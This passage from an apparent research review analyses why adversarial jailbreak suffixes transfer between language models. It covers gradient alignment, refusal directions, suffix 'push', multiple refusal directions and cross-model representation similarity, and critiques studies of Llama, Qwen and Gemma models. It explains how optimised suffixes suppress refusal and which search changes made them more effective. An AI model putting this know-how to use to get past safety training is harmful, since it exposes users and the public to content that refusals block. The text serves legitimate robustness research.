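| a to r | −2 | 1 |

The entries in the two columns now correspond to the same swaps, and the cosine between the columns is about 0.33. This is a token version of gradient alignment, with shared swaps in place of pixels. Comparing how the two models rank the swaps would be better still, because every score in a column includes the same contribution from removing token a, which changes the cosine but not the ranking.

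Alignment over tokens is less informative than alignment over pixels, however it is measured. An image attack can move along the whole gradient, so the cosine captures its entire first-order effect. A token swap uses only one row of the table. If the search picks p, the loss falls in both models, but if it picks r, the loss falls in A and rises in B. The cosine over all the rows is the same in both cases. Transfer depends on whether the few swaps that look best in the source model also lower the loss in the target, and they may not, even if the two models' gradients are similar over most of the vocabulary.

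### Why the approximation is weaker for text

The first-order formula works for short steps, but token swaps are long ones. For example, the function x² − x has a slope of −1 at x = 0. For a step of 0.1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.1, and the actual fall is 0.09. For a step of 2, it predicts a fall of 2, but the function rises by 2.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of the swaps it had shortlisted with the actual changes in loss. Within a single model, the agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they adjusted the ranking to penalise swaps between distant embeddings, agreement rose to 0.285, which supports the idea that long jumps cause much of the error. The comparison covered only shortlisted swaps, so the gradient could still be useful for separating promising tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.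 But if a source model's gradient is such a poor predictor of which shortlisted swaps will work on that model, sharing that gradient with a target model is weak evidence of which ones will work there.

Token swaps could also have very similar actual effects on the loss in two models whose gradients look unrelated, because the gradients are poor estimates of those effects in both. One prompt-injection search worked about as well with a random shortlist as with a gradient-based one, which gives this possibility some support. It may be better to compare the models' actual losses than their gradients.

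Differences between tokenizers are a second problem. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) compared the vocabularies of six models, including Llama 2, Qwen and GPT-4, and found that on average only 49% of one model's tokens exist in another's vocabulary. The figure depends on which vocabulary the overlap is measured from. If a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens were entirely contained in one of 152,000, the overlap would be 100% of the smaller vocabulary but 21% of the larger.

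Even when two models share a token, the target may merge it with a neighboring one. Suppose both models split "sunrise" into "sun" and "rise", and the search swaps "rise" for "flower". If the target has a single token for "sunflower", one swap in the source replaces two tokens with one in the target, and no single position in the target has a gradient that describes the change. One can still compare the target's losses on the two texts, but this measures the swap's effect directly and does not test whether gradient alignment explains it. Since suffixes sometimes transfer between models with very different tokenizers, gradient alignment on shared tokens can be at most part of the explanation.

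The length of the search also matters, because a suffix is built through many swaps and each one changes the text at which the next gradient is computed. Two models' gradients might align closely at the first swap and hardly at all at the hundredth. Predicting transfer from gradients would therefore require knowing how well they align throughout the search.

In principle, many small agreements could add up. Suppose 100 swaps each lower the source's loss by 0.03. If 60 of them lower the target's loss by 0.02 and the other 40 raise it by 0.02, the source's loss falls by 3.0 and the target's by 0.4. This is the text equivalent of a small cosine combined with a large change to an image. But the late fall in transfer that Zou and colleagues saw suggests that the search also increasingly fits the source's peculiarities. Gradient alignment alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

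### One-way transfer

Gradient alignment and agreement between two lists of token scores are both symmetric, so they can't alone explain transfer that runs mostly one way, as Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. In the formula for images, the asymmetry could come from the length of the target's gradient. Suppose model A's gradient has length 8, model B's has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.3. With ε = 0.5, an attack built on A raises B's loss by 0.3, compared with 1.0 for a direct attack on B. An attack built on B raises A's loss by 1.2, compared with 4.0 for a direct attack on A. In both directions, the transferred attack is 30% as strong as a direct attack on the same target.

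If differences in gradient length cause one-way transfer, the model that resists transferred attacks should also resist direct ones about as strongly. If that model is easy to attack directly but still resists suffixes from the other, something else must be responsible. This test would be noisy for suffixes, because repeated searches on one model can give very different results and two models may need their losses to fall by different amounts before they comply.

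### What researchers have measured in language models

Some early work connected geometry with attacks on language models, but only within a single model. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) studied triggers, short and mostly nonsensical strings that make a model produce a certain kind of text regardless of the rest of the input. Their main example made GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no safety training, write racist text. They suggested that a trigger works because the model represents it similarly to the text it was designed to produce.

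To test this, Subhash and colleagues took GPT-2's final-layer vectors for ten groups of sentences, averaged them over each sentence, and compressed the averages from 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250. The main trigger was near racist sentences, including ones not used to design it, and far from sentences on subjects such as climate change. Triggers about vaccination and a flat Earth were close to sentences on both sides of the argument, so their position may reflect the subject more than the harmful message. The main trigger also contained an ordinary word for a racial group, which could explain some of its closeness to racist text. Subhash and colleagues acknowledge that compression can also distort distances.

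They found that the same trigger worked on another model, OPT-350M, but did not compare the two models' geometry, and they describe transfer as an open problem. Their result therefore concerns universality and does not show whether a second model would place the string near the same text.

The closest thing to a measurement of gradient alignment between language models is a comparison of their losses. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took suffixes that differed by single-token swaps, ranked them by their loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and compared this ranking with those from seven smaller models. The average agreement was between 0.35 and 0.61, depending on the smaller model.

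It is unclear how much agreement these scores show. Zhao and colleagues describe 0 as no agreement and 1 as full agreement. If they used the ordinary rank correlation, the models agreed moderately well. But the formula they print halves the usual penalty for differences in rank, so two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5. If they used that formula, the reported range corresponds to ordinary correlations of about −0.30 to 0.22, which is little or no agreement.

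On either reading, Llama 2's closest relative, the cut-down version Sheared-LLaMA, had the lowest agreement score, and Google's Flan-T5, from an unrelated family, had the highest. This fits poorly with the idea that related models respond alike to the same swaps. But Llama's gradient had preselected the swaps, and two models can rank those tokens differently even if the tokens work better than most on both. Some of the smaller models, such as GPT-2, also have no safety training, so their losses may be a poor guide to how a second chat model would respond.

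A better test would use two chat models with the same tokenizer, so that every swap exists in both. Llama2-7B-Chat and DistilLlama2-7B, an imitation that Meade and colleagues trained from the same base model, would be a suitable pair. Suffixes fitted to the imitation had almost no effect on the original, although some suffixes fitted to the original did work on it. If gradient alignment explains this failure, the best swaps should differ between the two models, especially late in the search, and the imitation's best swaps should overlap more with those of models on which its suffixes do work. If they overlap just as much with the original's, gradients can't explain the failure, which might instead depend on how far the original's loss has to fall before it complies.

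## Does pushing a model away from its refusal direction explain transfer?

Gradients describe how a model would respond to small changes in its input. The refusal direction is closer to the outcome because it concerns the model's internal state just before it starts responding. Within a single model, suffixes that push this state further against the refusal direction are much more likely to work. The evidence between models comes from one pair of small models, and it doesn't explain why text fitted to one of them should also push the other against its refusal direction.

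### Finding the direction and testing it

Software wraps every message to a chat model in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the response begins. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations in every layer at the template tokens after the instruction. They then subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. For example, if the harmful average were (5, 2) and the harmless average (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0).

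This produces a candidate direction for every combination of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions. As the refusal direction, they chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour. They caution that its meaning is unclear, and that it might instead represent something like harm or danger.

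To remove the direction, they set the component along it to zero in every layer and at every token, so that (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). To add it, they add the whole difference in one layer, so that a harmless prompt at (1, 2) moves to (5, 2). The models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion weights, normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused far fewer with the direction removed. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

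Because these are interventions, they are good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show that refusal depends on it alone. Arditi and colleagues also compared permanently removing the direction with other attacks on HarmBench requests, using each model's default system message. On Qwen 7B, removal and GCG suffixes optimised for each request both succeeded about 79% of the time. On Llama 2 70B, removal succeeded 4.4% of the time and the suffixes 36%. Without the system message, removal succeeded 62.9% of the time on that model.

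Suffixes did much better than removing the component along this direction. A suffix may be able to push the component well below zero, whereas removal stops at zero. The suffixes also had the advantage of a separate search for each request. Even so, the gap suggests that on some models a successful suffix does more than suppress this one direction.

Arditi and colleagues then tested a single suffix on a single model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The activation at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instructions were alone or with a random string. With the suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions, apparently because the suffix had first drawn the model's attention away from the instruction. The random strings show that adding just any text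 doesn't cause this drop. But the team already knew that the suffix worked on this model, so the experiment couldn't show whether the amount of suppression separates good suffixes from bad ones, and it couldn't test transfer because it involved only one model.

### Push and orthogonal shift

Ball and colleagues collected enough suffixes to compare effective ones with ineffective ones. The revised version of their study, published in 2026 as *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, covers Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B. For each model, they generated 10,000 suffixes by running GCG from 100 different random starts on each of 100 harmful requests.

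For each pair of request and suffix, they took the activation at the end of the prompt with and without the suffix. The suffix push is

(activation without suffix · refusal direction) − (activation with suffix · refusal direction).

The orthogonal shift is the distance between the activations with and without the suffix, after subtracting each one's component along the refusal direction. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (3, 1) to (0.5, 2), the push is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The orthogonal shift is the distance from (0, 1) to (0, 2), which is 1.

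A push is negative if the suffix moves the activation towards refusal, but an orthogonal shift is a distance, so it doesn't show which way the activation moved. Moving from (3, 1) to (0.5, 0) would also give a shift of 1. Thousands of dimensions are at right angles to the refusal direction, so two suffixes with the same orthogonal shift may move the activation in very different directions.

Ball and colleagues also use the request's refusal component before any suffix is added, which they call refusal connectivity. In the example, it is 3. Refusal connectivity could help explain why suffixes succeed much more often on some requests than on others.

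### Results within each model

Ball and colleagues tried every suffix on every request except the one it was optimised for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged the responses, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65%. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes the odds of success. Because each request appears in thousands of pairs, the regression also gives every request and suffix its own baseline. Without these baselines, it would treat the pairs as independent and exaggerate the certainty of the results.

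The coefficients below come from regressions that include all three features and their interactions, except in the row for orthogonal shift alone. Each is the change in log odds when a feature rises by one standard deviation.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
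| Orthogonal shift alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Share of variance explained by the features | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |

All the coefficients are statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2. Push has the largest effect in every model but Vicuna. On Qwen, one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 when the other features are average, which would raise a 1% chance to about 17%. On Llama 3.2, the odds rise by a factor of 2.9, and a 1% chance becomes 2.8%. The features also explain much less of the variance on Llama 3.2. Much of the remaining variation there comes from differences among requests and among suffixes that the features don't capture.

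The signs for push and refusal connectivity fit a simple explanation, in which success depends on the activation's final refusal component, which is the starting component minus the push. For example, if the model complies when the final component is below 1, a push of 2.5 works on a request that starts at 3 and ends at 0.5, but not on one that starts at 4 and ends at 1.5. For a given push, a higher starting component should therefore reduce success, as it does in three of the four models.

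Refusal connectivity on its own had a significant effect only in Vicuna. This may be because requests that start with higher connectivity receive larger pushes. If suffixes bring most requests down to a similar level, the starting level will have little effect unless the regression controls for the size of the push.

Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. Alone, it predicts success in all four models, but when push is added to the regression, its coefficient turns negative in Vicuna and Llama 2 (from 2.54 to −0.28 in Llama 2). Presumably, suffixes that move the activation a long way tend to produce both a large push and a large orthogonal shift, so when push is left out, the coefficient on shift also reflects the effect of push.

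Even within one model, whether the shift's effect is positive or negative can depend on the push. In Qwen, the estimated effect of a larger shift is 0.29 when push is average. The interaction between shift and push is −0.91, so at one standard deviation above average push, the effect becomes 0.29 − 0.91 = −0.62. Ball and colleagues warn against reading much into the signs of interactions, but there is no consistent evidence that moving the activation at right angles to refusal helps a suffix.

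Similarity in meaning between requests adds little to the explanation of transfer. When Ball and colleagues added a measure of how similar the tested request was to the one the suffix was optimised for, the share of variance explained rose by at most 0.016. A suffix optimised for a request about fraud can therefore also work on dissimilar requests.

All of these results concern universality, since the suffixes were tested on the model they came from. They support the claim that successful suffixes suppress refusal in that model whatever the request, but they don't show whether the suffixes do the same in a different model.

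### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen and back

Ball and colleagues examined transfer between models for one pair only, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The same regression gave these results:

| | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 1.34 | −0.99 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.53 | 1.59 (not significant) |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.26 | −1.64 (not significant) |
| Share of variance explained by the features | 0.354 | 0.040 |

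For suffixes from Llama 3.2, one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success on Qwen by about 3.8. That effect is substantial, but the regression estimates a success rate of only about 0.15% for a typical request and suffix with average features. One more standard deviation of push raises that rate to 0.6%, and two raise it to about 2.2%. The three features and their interactions explain about a third of the variance.

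Each column uses 9,900 pairs, about a hundredth of the number within each model. That is 100 suffixes times 99 requests, which suggests that Ball and colleagues again left out the request each suffix was optimised for. If so, a suffix had to work on a new request and a new model at once, as in the 2023 tests on commercial models. A suffix that worked on Qwen only for its original request would not count. The results therefore mix universality with transfer, which partly explains the low base rate.

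Suffixes from Qwen almost never worked on Llama 3.2. The regression cannot estimate anything reliably from so few successes, which is how Ball and colleagues explain the lack of significant results. The coefficient of −0.99 is therefore not evidence that push hurts transfer or that it has no effect, but the results from Qwen to Llama 3.2 don't support the refusal account either.

Llama 3.2 may be harder to jailbreak, which would explain the one-way pattern. Its own suffixes succeed on it far less often than Qwen's do on Qwen. Suppose a suffix lowers the refusal component by 2 in both models, and both comply when that component falls below 1.5. If the request starts at 3 in Qwen and at 5 in Llama 3.2, it ends at 1 in Qwen, which complies, and at 3 in Llama 3.2, which refuses.

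Another possible explanation is that Qwen's suffixes exploit quirks of Qwen and hardly push Llama 3.2, while a search on a more resistant model has to find strings with a more general effect. To separate these explanations, one could compare how far Qwen's suffixes and Llama 3.2's own suffixes push Llama 3.2. If the pushes are similar but only Llama 3.2's suffixes work, neither explanation is enough.

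### Whose activations?

Ball and colleagues do not state which model's activations they used in the regressions between models. They remark that the results from Llama 3.2 to Qwen largely mirror those within Qwen, which suggests that they used the target model's activations. The coefficients are inconclusive. The one for refusal connectivity, −1.26, is close to Qwen's −1.29 and far from Llama 3.2's −0.18, but those for push and orthogonal shift, 1.34 and 0.53, are closer to Llama 3.2's 1.06 and 0.53 than to Qwen's 3.05 and 0.29.

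If the push was measured in Llama 3.2, then a suffix's effect inside one model helps predict its success on another, and an outsider could make that prediction without any access to the target model. If the push was measured in Qwen, the result is weaker. It shows that suffixes from Llama 3.2 work on Qwen in much the same way as Qwen's own suffixes do, when they might have worked in some other way. But it doesn't explain why text fitted to Llama 3.2 pushes Qwen at all.

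How far a suffix pushes the target model away from its refusal direction may also be nearly the same measurement as whether the jailbreak succeeded. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template, in cases where a model had wrongly accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the activations mostly resembled those for other instructions that were equally harmful, but at the end of the template they resembled those for instructions that had got the same response.

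The activation at the end of the template therefore seems to reflect mainly whether the model is about to refuse. Jailbroken prompts resemble harmless ones there, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out that this may only be because the model accepts both. If so, a low refusal component there would predict compliance in any successful jailbreak, whatever caused it.

Pushing a model away from its refusal direction is not the same as transfer, since the features leave most of the variance in transfer to Qwen unexplained. Adding or removing the direction does change what models do, so it is part of the process that produces the response. But it comes late in that process, and finding that successful suffixes push a model away from refusal doesn't explain why a suffix that works on one model also works on another.

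We still need a comparison of how far the same suffix pushes each model away from its refusal direction. Suppose 100 suffixes from Llama 3.2 push that model by amounts between 1 and 6. If the suffixes near 6 also push Qwen the most, the two models respond to the suffixes in a similar way, which could explain transfer. If the amounts in the two models are unrelated, a suffix's success on Qwen has little to do with how it works on Llama 3.2. It would also help to know whether the suffixes push Qwen further than random strings of the same length, the control that Arditi and colleagues used within one model.

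### What happened when researchers changed the push

Push and success could be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how strange the suffix is. Ball and colleagues therefore tried in three experiments to change the refusal component directly.

The researchers had Vicuna write ten rephrasings of each request, and measured how each one changed the request's refusal component and its vulnerability to suffixes. Rephrasings with a higher component were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variance. Vicuna could also present a request as hypothetical, which might make a model more willing to comply for reasons unrelated to the refusal component.

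In the other two experiments, Ball and colleagues added a term to the search's loss that rewards either push or orthogonal shift. They used Llama 3.2 and 20 requests, and tried six strengths for each term. With the best strength for push, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 pairs. With the best strength for orthogonal shift, it rose from 1.45% to 2.65% of 2,000 pairs, or from 29 successes to 53. Some of the stronger settings reduced success below the starting rate, in one case to 0.1%, probably because the added term outweighed the search's original goal.

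These results support a causal role for push, since success rose by about half when the search rewarded it. But the rates are very low, and picking the best of six strengths makes the gain look larger than it would on new data. The 2,000 pairs for orthogonal shift come from only 100 suffixes, so a few good ones could account for much of the difference. Rewarding orthogonal shift also helped at least as much, in relative terms, as rewarding push, which is a little surprising because orthogonal shift's coefficient for Llama 3.2 is only half as large.

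The three experiments show that a search which favours push can find somewhat more universal suffixes for Llama 3.2. None of them tested the suffixes on another model, so it is unknown whether those suffixes also transfer better. Checking this would have been a fairly direct test of the refusal account.

### More than one direction, and harmfulness apart from refusal

Measuring how far a suffix pushes a model away from its refusal direction assumes that the model has only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradients, rather than differences between average activations, to find directions that induce refusal when added and, when removed, suppress it without changing responses to harmless requests. They found sets of such directions, which they call concept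 cones.

A cone in this sense contains every combination of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. If (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are the basic directions, the cone includes (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) but not (1, −1, 0). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five basic directions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number grew. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more basic directions.

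Perpendicular refusal directions may still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the activation's alignment with another also fell in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that could be removed without changing the activation's alignment with the others in any layer, and found several of these too. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once increased the success rate, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual refusal direction. This suggests that the directions contribute separately to refusal.

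A suffix can weaken at least one of these other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues modified a suffix search to target a direction independent of the usual one. The resulting suffixes weakened it substantially and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Because the search was designed to weaken that direction, the result doesn't show how often ordinary suffixes work this way.

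The measurements by Ball and colleagues would be harder to interpret if models had several refusal directions. Suppose a model's refusal directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but a researcher measures push only along the first. A suffix that moves the activation from (3, 3, 0) to (3, 0, 0) has no push and an orthogonal shift of 3, even though it removes one of the two components that cause refusal. A suffix that moves the activation to (3, 6, 0) instead has the same push and shift but makes refusal more likely. Orthogonal shift would then help in some models and hurt in others, depending on whether their suffixes tend to move activations against or along the second direction. This may be why the sign of its effect changes between models, though no one seems to have tested it.

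Transfer would also become harder to predict. A search on the source model could succeed by suppressing whichever route to refusal is weakest there. If the target relies more on another route, the suffix may fail even though it had a large effect on the source and both models have a direction that governs refusal.

Suffixes also seem to leave a model's judgement of harmfulness mostly intact. Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction, and on Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. To check that the two directions have different effects, they asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no.

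They then looked at prompts that had successfully jailbroken Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. When the prompts used suffixes, the refusal signal was low, but a classifier based on the harmfulness signal still labelled 91% to 100% of them as harmful. When the prompts used persuasion instead, it labelled only 42% to 75% as harmful. So a suffix seems to stop the model from refusing a prompt that it still represents as harmful, while persuasion more often changes whether the model represents the prompt as harmful.

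Two models that detect harm in the same requests are not necessarily vulnerable to the same suffixes, because suffixes mostly act on a later step. On the refusal account, a suffix would transfer only if the models were alike in how they get from detecting harm to refusing, and in how the suffix interrupts this process.

### Do refusal directions correspond across models?

Refusal directions in different models have different coordinates, so researchers need a map between the two activation spaces to compare them. They usually run both models on the same prompts and fit a linear map from the source model's activations to the target's. They then apply the map to the source's refusal direction and add the result to the target's activations or remove it from them. If this controls refusal in the target, the two directions might seem to correspond.

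But the test can succeed even if the two models have nothing in common except that each separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) warns that a flexible map can construct the target's own refusal direction. Suppose the map fits well enough to send the source's average activation on harmful prompts to the target's, and likewise for harmless prompts. Because the map is linear, it must also send the difference between the source's averages to the difference between the target's. Those differences are the refusal directions, so the source's direction, once mapped, will match the target's.

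The same paper therefore used a stricter test that allows only a rotation. It compared models that use attention with models built on a selective scan, a mechanism that carries forward a running summary of the text. It reports that a rotation maps the refusal representation in one architecture onto that in the other. As a control, the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing source and target activations from different texts. A classifier carried over from the source model then scored 0.33, below the chance level of 0.5.

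A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it has much less freedom than a general linear map. But a rotation can still turn any one direction into any other, and the prompts used for fitting included both harmful and harmless ones. The result is convincing to the extent that one rotation also lines up many other features. If the mismatched control also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it would fail whether the models shared a detailed representation or only a rough division between the two groups.

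It would be better to fit the map without any refusal data, so that it has no examples from which to construct the target's direction. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses maps of this kind to carry refusal-suppressing directions between models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) took a similar approach for directions that control other behaviours. It built the map from the vectors that each model uses to turn its final activation into next-token predictions. Directions from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 had mostly the same effects on the 8B version as on their own models. However, these models are from one family, and the method depends on their prediction vectors being arranged similarly.

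Even a perfect correspondence between two models' representations would not be enough for suffixes to transfer. In these experiments, a researcher with access to both models takes a direction from one and applies it directly to the other. A suffix has to produce the change through each model's own processing of the text. The maps also describe how models represent ordinary prompts, and suffixes are very unlike ordinary text.

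The templates are another obstacle to transfer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues removed the template tokens after the instruction and found that refusal of harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% on Qwen 2, so part of the decision to refuse seems to form at these tokens. They come immediately after the suffix and differ between model families. To transfer, a suffix has to interfere with refusal at the target model's own template tokens, which the search did not use.

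*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* gives some evidence that transfer fails because adversarial strings divert the source model's attention from the words that reveal harmful intent, but do not have the same effect on the target. A suffix could therefore fail to transfer even between models with closely matching refusal directions, because it may divert attention from the harmful words in only one of them.

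## Do models with similar representations share jailbreaks?

Two models can each have a refusal direction and still organise the rest of their activations quite differently. The broadest geometric account concerns this wider organisation. It predicts that a jailbreak for one model is more likely to work on another if both models place the same harmless prompts close together. Open models mostly fit this prediction, but few of the jailbreaks in the evidence are optimised suffixes. Models with similar representations also tend to be similar in other ways that could explain the result.

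Most of the evidence comes from a study by Angell and colleagues of 20 open models and 33 types of jailbreak. The 2025 version was titled *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, and the 2026 conference version is titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. Angell and colleagues already argued in the first version that similarity causes transfer, relying mainly on a training experiment. The causal claim is now in the title too, and in the new abstract Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) present transfer as a consequence of aligned representations.

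### Comparing neighbours

Angell and colleagues measured similarity using 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They recorded each model's activation at the last token before the response, about 80% of the way through its layers. For each model, they then listed the 100 closest other instructions to every instruction, based on these activations. The similarity score for two models is the overlap between their lists.

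Suppose a prompt's three nearest neighbours are {a, b, c} in model A and {b, c, d} in model B. The lists share two of four distinct neighbours, so the overlap score is 2/4, or 0.5. With lists of 100, a score of 0.5 means the models share about 67 neighbours per prompt. Two unrelated lists would share about one, giving a score of about 0.005.

Angell and colleagues chose the 80% depth because similarity there predicted transfer best. That makes sense for building a predictor, but the relationship would probably be somewhat weaker at a depth chosen in advance.

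### Ranking jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues applied each of the 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from every model, and GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score across the ten responses, and the jailbreak counts as a success if at least one response scores 0.5 or more. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08, but the jailbreak still succeeds. Repeated sampling made a large difference, because the ten scores included both 0 and 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

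For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four jailbreaks have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source, and only the first and third succeed on the target. The success was stronger in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure (0.9 against 0.7, 0.9 against 0.1, and 0.4 against 0.1), so the AUROC is 0.75.

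A high AUROC means that two models are vulnerable to jailbreaks in roughly the same order, but it does not measure how many jailbreaks transfer. Suppose one target complies with the 5,000 jailbreaks that are strongest on the source, and another complies with only the strongest 50. Both have a perfect AUROC, although a hundred times as many jailbreaks transfer to the first. A resistant target can therefore have a high AUROC even if almost nothing works on it. This is one way to reconcile the result with the failure of suffixes to transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat, neither of which is among the 20 models.

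### The result for 20 models

No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC. AUROC varied more among less similar pairs, and some of them also scored high. Similarity therefore looks closer to a sufficient condition for sharing jailbreaks than a necessary one. However, there can't be much data on highly similar pairs, because Angell and colleagues rarely saw similarities above 0.5.

Some jailbreaks are plausibly stronger than others on every model, since the 33 strategies range from elaborate role-play to requests with the vowels removed. This would raise the AUROC of every pair of models, so even pairs with dissimilar representations could score high.

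Angell and colleagues also averaged the AUROC over both directions, which hides any one-way transfer like that between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

Only two of the listed strategies are optimised suffixes, and together they make up about 6% of the prompts. The rest are mostly methods such as persuasion, role-play, encoding the request or imposing odd formatting rules. Judging by their names, both sets of suffixes were optimised by other researchers on other models. If so, a suffix's strength on the "source" model already reflects transfer from another model, and this part of the study does not test whether a suffix optimised on model A works on model B.

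Results for the other strategies might still apply to suffixes if all jailbreaks work in a similar way inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from the activations for one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, dissimilar classes less effective, which suggests a common mechanism. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that persuasion is more likely than a suffix to change whether a model represents a request as harmful. Five of the 33 strategies are forms of persuasion, and whether two models represent harm alike may matter more for those than for suffixes.

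### Family and size

The 20 models come from three families (seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen). They form 190 pairs, 57 of them within a family. (Angell and colleagues report 380 because they count each pair once in each direction.) Models in the same family tend to share training data, a tokenizer and a chat template, and probably much of their safety training. Any of these could make two models both represent prompts similarly and be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues also take the activation at the end of the chat template, which may add to the similarity within families.

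The published analysis plots all the pairs together. A simple check would be to look only at the 133 pairs from different families. If similarity still predicted the AUROC for those pairs, common ancestry could not be the whole explanation.

The relationship was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of their models are that large, which gives 15 pairs. Three of the six are successive versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama, and pairs of these versions are likely to score high on both measures. Six models are too few to separate the effect of scale from that of model family.

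Model size could also produce some of the correlation. Several jailbreak strategies encode the request, for example in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A small model that can't decode the text can't answer it, so many of the same jailbreaks will fail on two small models. If models of similar ability also represent ordinary instructions similarly, similar representations would predict shared jailbreaks even if they didn't cause them.

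### Training one model to imitate another

To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer improved. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's responses. The student was the source of the attack and the teacher was the target. They trained the student on the teacher's responses to harmless instructions and on its own refusals of harmful ones, but on none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

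With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, distillation raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs the teacher and student came from different families, so a shared origin can't explain the change. When both came from the same family, distillation had almost no effect on similarity.

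The increase may be smaller on new prompts, because Angell and colleagues seem to have measured the overlap on prompts from the training data. The students were trained on Alpaca instructions, and the similarity measure uses them too.

Transfer improved in all three pairs. For the existing 10,329 jailbreaks, this means that a jailbreak's strength on the student became a better predictor of whether it works on the target. The target's responses to those prompts are the same before and after the student is trained, so the transfer rate changes only because different jailbreaks count as strong on the student. Suppose the target complies with jailbreaks A, B and C. If A, B, D and E are strong on the student before training, the transfer rate is 2 out of 4. If A, B, C and D are strong afterwards, it is 3 out of 4.

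The rate could also rise because training makes the student harder to jailbreak. Suppose only A and B still work on it. The transfer rate is then 2 out of 2, even if the student has become no more like the teacher, because the remaining jailbreaks are the ones that work on most models. Testing on an unrelated third model would help to distinguish this explanation from increased similarity. If the student's strong jailbreaks also began to work better on that model, the gain would have little to do with similarity to the teacher. Angell and colleagues report transfer only to the teacher.

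Ma and colleagues found something similar with images, where a network trained to imitate another also produced better attacks on networks it had not imitated.

The second transfer result is more relevant to suffixes. Angell and colleagues optimised suffixes on each student before and after distillation, then tried them on the teacher. Among suffixes that worked well on the student, those from the distilled version transferred better in all three student-teacher pairs, however strictly they defined "worked well". This is the best evidence in the study that making two models more alike makes them share optimised suffixes, but it comes from three pairs and one type of attack. They also used the best checkpoint from each training run, which would exaggerate the gain if "best" meant best at transfer.

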